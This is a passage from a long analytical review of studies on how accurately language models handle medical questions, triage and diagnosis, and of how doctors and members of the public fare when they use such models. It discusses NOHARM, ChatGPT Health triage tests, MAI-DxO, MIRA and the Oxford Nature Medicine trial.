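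The cases are also ones where a doctor wanted a specialist's help. Klaus and MacCarthy write that GPT-5.5's health-related responses could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because most questions people ask a chatbot are probably easier than these consultations. But patients usually describe their problems less precisely than doctors do.

#### Physicians with and without AI

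Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 qualified US physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with internet search and medical references but no AI tools, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with anything they liked. The researchers marked the 606 plans the same way as the models' answers. Plans scored higher for including the right actions and avoiding wrong ones, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

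Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gain was modest, and they still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used the chat, they exchanged only 1.8 messages per case on average, and those who sent more did no better. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans. Combining each physician's plan with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would have produced a higher score than either had alone, so the physicians also contributed things the model had missed.

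Random assignment makes the comparison between conditions fairly strong evidence that AI improved the written plans. The gap was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who did not, but this is weaker evidence because better or more careful physicians may have been more likely to use it.

The comparison between physicians and models working alone is harder to interpret because, as with HealthBench Professional, doctors may not write down everything they would do. Penalizing long answers barely changed the ranking of the models, but it does not correct for what the doctors left out. The cases were also puzzling outpatient problems outside the physicians' specialties, where a general doctor has the most to gain from help.

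### Triage advice from consumer chatbots

A doctor may notice a bad recommendation, but a member of the public who asks a model whether a symptom is urgent often has nobody to check the reply. Deciding how soon a patient needs care is called triage. Judging a case less urgent than it is (under-triage) can be fatal, while over-triage mostly wastes time and money.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested it on 60 vignettes, made from 30 scenarios that were each written with and without findings such as laboratory values. They ran each vignette in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency each time. Three physicians had set the right answers using clinical guidelines. The table covers the 30 vignettes with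 a single right answer.

| Right level of urgency | Responses | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0 |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9 |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4 |

ChatGPT Health did worst on the least and most urgent cases. It usually recommended a doctor's appointment for patients who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to an emergency department. Much more worryingly, it recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%).

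The 64 responses come from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Pooling the two tests would lower the under-triage rate from 51.6% to about 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies well but had trouble when the danger depended on how the illness was likely to develop.

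In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its advice 13.3% of the time when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable. A more serious problem was that the crisis banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one.

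#### The effect of the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the original prompt forced a choice of letter and forbade clarifying questions, which is not how patients use chatbots. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. Two language models converted free-text answers to the four triage levels. The emergency column covers the four vignettes behind the original study's headline rate, and the other column covers all 60.

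| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable answers, all cases (%) | Emergencies under-triaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one of four letters | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Patient's wording, one of four letters | 84.4 | 20.8 |

The under-triage rate ranged from about 17% to 50% on the same facts. When the case was in the patient's wording, all the free-text answers counted as under-triage recommended being seen the same day. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no test results, the answers usually advised checking glucose and ketones at once and going to the emergency department if they were high or could not be checked. The language models that scored the answers counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours". About 60% of all free-text answers to cases in the patient's wording made urgent care depend on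 something the patient could check or report, but a single-message test does not let the patient reply.

A physician on the team also reviewed a sample of 23 difficult answers and considered 20 of them safe. On 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range only six times. One reviewer's opinion doesn't outweigh guidelines and a panel of three, but it suggests some of the measured error is disagreement among doctors.

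Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case against treating 51.6% as a general rate for AI triage. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they tested the kind of model it uses, not the product itself. They also found no format in which the models reliably sent the asthma patient to the emergency department when his case included no test results. Whether that is an error depends on how urgently a man needs care when four doses from his inhaler have failed but he can still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this an emergency in which no experienced clinician would delay care, but the reviewing physician disagreed.

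Results from other triage tests are mixed. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, 90% of the recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini and the online symptom checker of the UK's NHS 111 service matched the reference standard. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to hospital, while NHS 111 recommended a phone call with a nurse for a case of acute glaucoma, which can cause blindness. Both chatbots also overstated the urgency of a kidney infection. Five emergencies are too few to rank the three services.

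*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases of emergency under-triage, all of which the chatbots rated with high confidence. They gave high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, so their confidence gave users no useful warning of these errors.

### Fairness, privacy and manipulation

An answer can be medically correct and still be unsafe, for example if the model reveals another patient's details. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 questions on fairness, privacy, resilience, robustness and truthfulness. Some questions use everyday language or contain misspellings, and others invite the model to agree with a false statement. The team, which included the University of Virginia's Aidong Zhang, tested 16 models. Every group of models scored higher on ordinary medical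 questions than on safety.

Models did worst on race equity, with an average score of 0.11 and none above 0.5. The researchers wrote matching cases that differed only in race, ethnicity or sex, asked for predictions of death risk or health costs, and treated a model as equitable if its prediction stayed the same. This rule is strict, because average life expectancy differs between men and women, so a slightly different risk estimate for each is not always unfair. A difference by race is harder to defend when everything else in the record is identical.

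Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex on ChatGPT Health's triage advice, but their data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. A model may also give patients the same advice regardless of race or sex while predicting different outcomes for them.

Five medical professionals answered 200 of the MedGuard questions and on average scored higher than the four models chosen for comparison, especially on fairness and resistance to manipulation. Telling the models to behave safely produced small and inconsistent improvements. A cautionary prompt had worked better in the Mount Sinai test, perhaps because it warned of one specific problem.

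### Newer models, human mistakes and observed harm

Supporters reply that error rates are falling, which is mostly consistent with the evidence. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study of 37 emergency department patients, ChatGPT gave unsafe triage advice in 15 cases with GPT-3.5 and in eight with GPT-4. The symptom checkers Ada and WebMD gave unsafe advice in five and seven cases, so the GPT-4 version had only caught up with older software.

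Progress has been uneven since then. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports results from the first version of NOHARM, which counted severe errors per 100 cases. GPT-4o mini made 40.1 and GPT-5 made 14.5, but o4-mini, which is newer than GPT-4o mini, made 39.9. These figures can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 8.9%, which is the share of cases with a potentially severe error. Wu and colleagues ran most of their latest tests in May and June 2026, so the best models in December probably do better.

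People give harmful advice too. In the first version of NOHARM, AI systems outperformed ten internal medicine physicians on safety, and the leading models also did better in the randomised study of 101 physicians. Both comparisons used written plans, so the doctors couldn't examine patients or ask questions. Sumant Ranji, who directs patient safety work at a San Francisco hospital and co-wrote NOHARM, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test is triage in practice, where "currently human clinicians have the upper hand".

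The fair comparison depends on what the patient would otherwise do. A chatbot that misses a critical action in one case in eleven is a poor substitute for a specialist who would see the patient tomorrow, but it may be much better than nothing for someone who would wait months for an appointment or ignore the symptom, judging by the 37% rate for inaction.

These studies rate potential harm, not actual injuries. To estimate the injury rate, researchers would need to multiply the rate of severe errors by the chance that someone acts on an error and the chance that doing so causes an injury. For example, if 9% of answers contained a severe error, people acted on half of those errors, and one in five of the errors they acted on injured the patient, 0.9% of answers would lead to an injury. The one-half and one-in-five figures are invented, because none of these studies measured those rates.

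Following a model's medical advice can cause real injury. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but their answers were incomplete.

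One case shows that serious harm is possible but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. In a survey of 70 clinicians in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, 91.8% had come across medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The survey was small, and the clinicians reported what they had seen and feared, not injuries they had traced to a model.

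## Whether the knowledge holds up on patient cases

The person who writes an exam question does much of a doctor's work before the candidate reads it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, criticizes most tests of diagnosis for giving a model the history, examination findings and test results all at once, then asking it to pick a diagnosis from a fixed set.

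The MedQA question about Parkinson's disease describes the telltale signs and offers five drugs, only one of which is right. In a clinic, the same man might say only that he has slowed down and that his wife is worried. His doctor would have to consider depression, an underactive thyroid and arthritis as well as Parkinson's, and ask which medicines he takes, because some drugs for nausea and psychosis cause the same stiffness. Watching him walk and perhaps ordering a blood test would shorten the list of possible causes, but two good neurologists might still choose different first treatments.

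A diagnosis therefore involves gathering information, ordering tests and revising an opinion as results arrive. The last of these has a standard mathematical form:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of appendicitis, which is odds of 0.43. A finding that is eight times as common in appendicitis raises the odds to 3.4, or a chance of 77%. If the next finding is only a third as common in appendicitis, the chance falls back to 53%. (The numbers are invented.)

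Doctors rarely do this arithmetic, but the formula separates two abilities. Exams test whether candidates know that a finding points to appendicitis, but hardly test whether they would think to look for it or would then adjust their estimate of how likely appendicitis is by the right amount.

### Early models on hospital records

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) is the best-known early test of whether models can apply clinical knowledge to patient cases. It used the records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database. Every patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). A model read the patient's history, chose which examination findings, blood tests and scans to request, and then gave a diagnosis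 and a treatment plan. In an easier version, it received all the information at once.

The models were open and built on Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. When given the information they needed, the best of them reached the right diagnosis in 73% of cases, compared with 89% for physicians. One model recognised only 13% of the cases of inflamed gallbladder. The models did worse when they had to request the information themselves. They also departed from guidelines, misread laboratory results and changed their diagnoses when the same findings came in a different order.

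Llama 2 had scored above the usual pass mark on MedQA, so in 2023 a passing score was a poor guide to performance on real cases. Strict marking does not explain the poor results, because Hager and colleagues accepted any medically correct name for a disease. They had to refuse requests for tests that the hospital had not run, but they argue that the records contained everything needed for a diagnosis. The models are now more than three years old, so the result is best read as a record of how models performed at the time.

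Within a year or so, the better models seldom failed for lack of facts. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models on difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. The raters, who agreed closely on how to sort the answers, blamed missing knowledge for 32.3% of the early Gemini 1.0 Pro's errors, but only 4.2% of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Most of GPT-4o's errors (72.9%) came from ignoring key clues, while most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (54.7%) came from misreading clues it had noticed.

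### Revising a judgement

The script concordance test directly measures how people revise a hypothesis when they get new information. Medical schools already use it, and Kün-Darbois, Annweiler and colleagues studied it with students in Angers, France, in *Script concordance test acceptability and utility for assessing medical students’ clinical reasoning* (2022). Each item gives a short case and a hypothesis, such as a blood clot in the lung. It then adds one new fact and asks how much more or less likely that fact makes the hypothesis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

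The test has no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same items, and a candidate's credit depends on how many of them agree:

credit for an answer = panel members who chose it ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose six of ten doctors choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +1 earns a full point, +2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth. A candidate who adjusts in the right direction but by too much therefore loses marks, which would not happen on MedQA.

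In *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 750 of these items. The items came from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, so contamination is unlikely to explain the scores. The researchers compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training.

OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. The models matched or beat the students on several sets but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. Training for long reasoning did not reliably help, since o1-preview scored 58.2% and DeepSeek-R1 55.5%, both below GPT-4o. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, so they tended to change their judgments too much in response to a new fact.

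A score of 67.8% here is better than it looks next to a MedQA score, because an expert who sometimes disagrees with the panel also scores below 100%. The comparison with doctors is more informative, though slightly unfair to the models, since doctors trained in the same tradition as the panel will share its habits as well as its judgement. But the overconfidence fits what other researchers found when they asked models of that period how sure they were of their exam answers.

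### Listing the possible diagnoses

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) contains the most widely reported critical result on newer models. The study tested 21 models, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each vignette, the model first considers the **differential diagnosis**, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms, then chooses tests, makes a final diagnosis and plans treatment.

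All the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, according to *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, a release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. But they often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

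The 80% figure depends heavily on the marking. The model had to select all the options that applied, and its answer counted as a failure unless it included every right option and no wrong one. If a model judges each option correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, it gets a question with k options fully right with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and 15 options, that is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so a model that was right about nine options in ten would fail about 79% of such questions. Final diagnosis questions need far fewer correct judgements, so the same rule penalises them much less.

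The study's own statistics also show that the gap between the stages is real but much smaller than the headline suggests. In a regression across all the models, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis. That would put accuracy on the differential at around 70%, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate above 80% unless the accuracy figure gives credit for partly correct answers.

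The failure rate also doesn't show that models settle on one answer too early, because a model fails the question whether it selects only one disease or selects all the right ones plus an unlikely one. To tell these errors apart, the researchers would need to count missed options and extra options separately.

Other researchers have marked differentials far more leniently. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) had a model write a list of possible diagnoses for each of 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). A list counted as correct if the true diagnosis was among its first ten entries. The model succeeded on 59.1% of the cases, and clinicians working without help on 33.6%. Neither rule is obviously right. A doctor needs a list that includes the true disease and any dangerous disease that a test should exclude, but the ten-entry rule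 checks only for the true disease.

Rao and colleagues also combined accuracy in the study's five domains into a score called PrIME-LLM. They plotted the five accuracies as a pentagon and divided its area by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy a everywhere scores a² on the measure. The models' overall accuracies ran from 0.81 to 0.90, which square to 0.66 and 0.81, and their reported scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78. So the wider spread, which the researchers present as an advantage of their measure, comes mostly from squaring. The measure also ranks the models in almost the same order as overall accuracy does.

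The models probably scored lower because the researchers left optional reasoning settings off, disabled web search and provided no other tools. This was a reasonable way to compare the base models, but a doctor using GPT-5 would normally have at least some of these features. However, the vignettes are public and may have been in the training data, which could have raised the scores. No clinicians took the test, so nobody knows how often a doctor would have selected exactly the right set of answers.

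### Cases that a model has to investigate

Microsoft's MAI-DxO comes closer to a real clinical investigation. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as an "orchestrator", software that has a language model act as a panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient, which findings matter and which tests to order, and updates its working diagnosis along the way.

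The test cases are diagnostic puzzles from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the NEJM. A physician or a model starts with a short summary. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the rest of the case and reveals a finding only on request. This continues until the physician or the model commits to a diagnosis.

The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the 304 NEJM cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

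Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized the preprint because its physicians worked without the textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues that doctors normally have, and because 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. In the *Science* version, which partly addresses these criticisms, references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but the physicians still trailed MAI-DxO by 47.

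However, the physicians were generalists working alone on cases that a hospital would pass to specialists or a team. The NEJM chooses its cases because they are puzzling, so 36% is not an estimate of how often family doctors diagnose correctly. The emergency cases make a fairer comparison, and the gap there was still large, at 33 points.

Much of MAI-DxO's performance on the hard cases comes from the underlying model. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's coverage, gives scores on these cases for several models with and without MAI-DxO.

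| Model | With a simple prompt (%) | With MAI-DxO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | almost 69 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | about 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | almost 87 |

GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, was more than twice as accurate as the physicians with references. Adding MAI-DxO raised its accuracy by about four points and cut the estimated cost of a case from $8,400 to about $5,400. GPT-5.5 gained 15 points from MAI-DxO. It is newer than GPT-5 and presumably knows at least as much medicine, so the larger gain probably came from investigating the cases better. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO made almost no difference to either model.

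The simulation also omits some of the difficulty of real practice, because the Gatekeeper answers every question clearly and in writing, unlike a frightened or confused patient. When a physician or a model requests a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a result, and the interface doesn't show which results are real. The appendix to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* marks the invented results in one case, a 63-year-old woman who was short of breath on exertion. The researchers ran that case on the day the journal published it, so the model could not have seen it in training. The model may have seen older cases in training, which could have helped it diagnose them.

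The researchers scored only the diagnosis and the cost of reaching it, so the simulation provides no evidence on the quality of treatment or patients' health. Microsoft nonetheless titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients would talk to MAI-DxO alongside their ordinary care.

### Newer tests on hospital records

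Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, tested an agent called MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) on hospital records. MIRA works inside a sealed test version of an electronic health record, where it can take a history, order tests and prescribe treatment. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that it can choose from more than 85,000 options across eleven tools. MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians.

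This is a harder test than choosing among four answers, because most of the 85,000 options are wrong for any given patient. TU Dresden (2026), the team's university, reports that MIRA also identified missing information by itself and prepared treatment decisions. However, MIRA's patients were simulations built from records, and it never had to examine anyone. Records also favour anyone who follows the usual path, since they contain results for the tests the original doctors chose to order. On the other hand, MIRA ran on a base model already out of date when the paper appeared, so a newer one would probably do better.

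*Nature* published a study of AMIE, a conversational system from Google, at the same time. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that AMIE did as well as 21 primary care physicians across 100 multi-visit scenarios, and better in some respects, including treatment accuracy. Actors played the patients, and everyone communicated by text chat, an unfamiliar way for most doctors to work.

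Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess ran the test closest to ordinary practice. They gave o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, the written notes on 76 patients already treated in the emergency department. Using the notes available at triage, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67.1% of patients. The better of two attending physicians who read the same notes did so for 55.3%.

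Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient whose records included a history of lupus. The model found this history and correctly suggested that inflammation of the heart, which lupus can cause, explained the illness. A tired doctor could easily miss such a detail in a long record.

At triage, the model was right for about 51 patients and the physician for about 42. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on that 12-percentage-point difference is about 15 points either way, so the lead could be partly or wholly luck. The lead was also smaller later in the visit, when the notes contained more. Smithsonian magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* reports that the comparison used only written documentation. The physicians could not see or question the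 patients, which takes away much of what an emergency doctor relies on.

### Strengths and weaknesses across medical work

Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the rest in *MedHELM*, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. With help from 29 clinicians, they listed 121 medical tasks in five categories and matched them to 35 benchmarks, about half of them new. The preprint gives these score ranges for nine models, out of a maximum of 1.

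| Category | Scores |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Support for clinical decisions | 0.56 to 0.72 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53 to 0.63 |

The models did best at writing and worse on decisions about patients and administrative work. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both reasoning models, had the highest win rates in head-to-head comparisons, at 66% and 64%.

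The ranking of the categories needs some caution because the tasks were marked in different ways. A panel of language models graded much of the free text, while many of the decision tasks had a fixed answer. Graders can give a fluent but mediocre note a fairly high mark, but a wrong answer to a fixed question earns nothing. The panel agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), though neither figure is high.

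These nine models date from early 2025 or before, so MedHELM doesn't show that the models of late 2026 score 0.6 on clinical decisions. The categories' order of difficulty may have changed less than the scores, since administrative tasks were still among the hardest for much newer models in InclusionMed's tests.

### How far the evidence conflicts

The critical and favourable studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest. They differ in the age of the models, the task and the doctors who took part. The table gives the studies' main results. The MAI-DxO rows are for GPT-5, and Сизов reports higher scores on both sets of cases with GPT-5.5.

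| Study | Model | Task | Model (%) | Physicians (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues | Llama 2 family (2023) | Diagnose four abdominal diseases with full information | 73 | 89 |
| McCoy and colleagues | o3 (2025) | Judge how a new fact changes a hypothesis | 67.8 | Senior doctors higher |
| Rao and colleagues | 21 models (2024 to 2025) | Final diagnosis with full information | Over 90 | Not tested |
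| Emergency department study | o1-preview (2024) | Diagnose from triage notes | 67.1 | 55.3 |
| Ferber and colleagues | MIRA (older base model) | Investigate and diagnose from records | 87.8 | 78.1 |
| MAI-DxO, NEJM cases | GPT-5 (2025) | Investigate and diagnose | 83 | 36 |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | GPT-5 (2025) | Investigate and diagnose | 80 | 47 |

The age of the models accounts for the sharpest contrast. Hager and colleagues and Ferber and colleagues both tested models on hospital records. In Hager's study, the best model scored 16 points below the physicians even though it was given all the information. In Ferber's, MIRA scored about 10 points above the physicians although it had to request the information it needed. The diseases, physicians and tasks differed, so the 26-point swing is not an exact measure of progress, but it is hard to see what besides better models could account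 for most of it. Hager's 2024 result was a fair criticism of the models of its day, but it is not good evidence against those of 2026.

On the script concordance test, o1-preview scored 58.2%, below senior residents, but in the emergency department study it did at least as well as attending physicians. The model's release date cannot explain the difference, because both studies tested the same model. Both results can be true because a doctor or a model can overreact to a new finding and still name the right disease. If the true chance of a clot in the lung is 70%, a model that puts it at 95% still names the most likely diagnosis. But the overestimate matters when someone has to decide whether to order another scan or start a risky drug.

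GPT-5 was also tested in two studies with opposite headline findings. Rao and colleagues included GPT-5 with its reasoning setting turned off among the models they tested, and their study emphasises poor early reasoning. In Microsoft's simulation, GPT-5 was given only a short summary at the start of each hard case and still reached the right diagnosis 78.9% of the time. It could hardly have done that without asking sensible questions and following up several possibilities. This seems to me the best evidence against the view that current models only recognise a diagnosis once they are given all the facts.

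The physicians' scores varied even more than the models', from 22% on NEJM puzzles without references to 89% on four common abdominal diseases. A claim that a model is better than doctors therefore means little unless it specifies which doctors, which cases and which resources. A generalist with an hour and a textbook is a reasonable comparison for a tool that would replace an online search in a family practice, but specialists are the better comparison for a tool that would replace a referral. None of these studies compared models with a team of specialists on the kind of case that team handles.

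Two of the critics' points still hold after this matching. First, 2025 models were worse than experienced doctors at judging how much a new fact should change an opinion, and no one appears to have repeated the test on the newest models. Second, models are still worse at listing all the possible diagnoses than at making the final diagnosis, even if the all-or-nothing marking exaggerated the gap. An incomplete list is likely to lead to the kind of severe omission that NOHARM's physicians found in written plans, such as a test that wasn't ordered because nobody thought of the disease.

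The supporters' claim has also been shown only for patients whose cases had already been written up. In the emergency department study, a nurse or a doctor had talked to the patient and decided what to write down, including the history of lupus. In the simulations, the answers came from a published case or a hospital record that clinicians had put together. Models that score about 95% on MedQA can evidently apply much of the knowledge it tests to such cases, often better than a generalist who has the same text. The studies don't show how the models would do if the patient forgot to mention the lupus.

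## What happens when patients and doctors use the models

People who ask a chatbot about their health have to decide what to type, interpret the reply and choose what to do. Doctors who use one have to decide when to trust its answers. Researchers have run randomised trials with both groups, and in most of them people using a model did worse than the model alone.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, is the main trial with members of the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had a health problem and decide what to do about it.

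Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to a bleed around the brain. They agreed on the best response to each from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. In one, the patient was a 20-year-old engineering student who developed a severe headache at the cinema.

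The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group that could use any source they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a response and naming the conditions behind that choice. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

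The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often (in %) each model was right.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Chose the right response when given the full scenario | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

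On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants in all three chatbot groups named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time.

The paper's abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's, but the chatbot users were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if chatbot users named one about a third of the time, the control group did so roughly 47% of the time. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of response, and participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

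The models' own advice on what to do was mediocre. If every participant had followed it, the rate of correct choices would have risen only from 43% to about 56%.

### Where the knowledge was lost

Some of the models' knowledge went unused because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, describes a participant with the gallstones scenario who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion.

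Participants also often failed to use correct suggestions. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one, so participants used at most about half of the correct suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

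The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot was right at first but added wrong suggestions once the participant gave more details. In another, it gave a participant in the UK an incomplete US phone number to call and also recommended Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

Two participants with the headache scenario, which describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a life-threatening bleed around the brain), told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One received a reply that this might be a migraine or tension headache, with advice to rest in a dark room and take painkillers. The other received advice to go to an emergency department at once because of a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis.

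Only the participant who got the right advice wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, so the model was right to give it weight. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are also warning signs, and a doctor would have asked the other participant when the headache began. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, told the newspaper that "very small words make very big differences".

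### Whether other tests predicted the result

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions or conversations with a simulated patient would have predicted how people did.

The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above the pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. Some conditions had few questions, such as tinnitus with six, so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

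GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right response 57.3% of the time. They were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or none did.

The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict real participants' accuracy from simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better, real people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the response and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error were mostly at least as large as the slopes, but the data rule out a close match. This is a reason for caution about any medical test that uses a language model to simulate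 the patient.

### Objections to the trial

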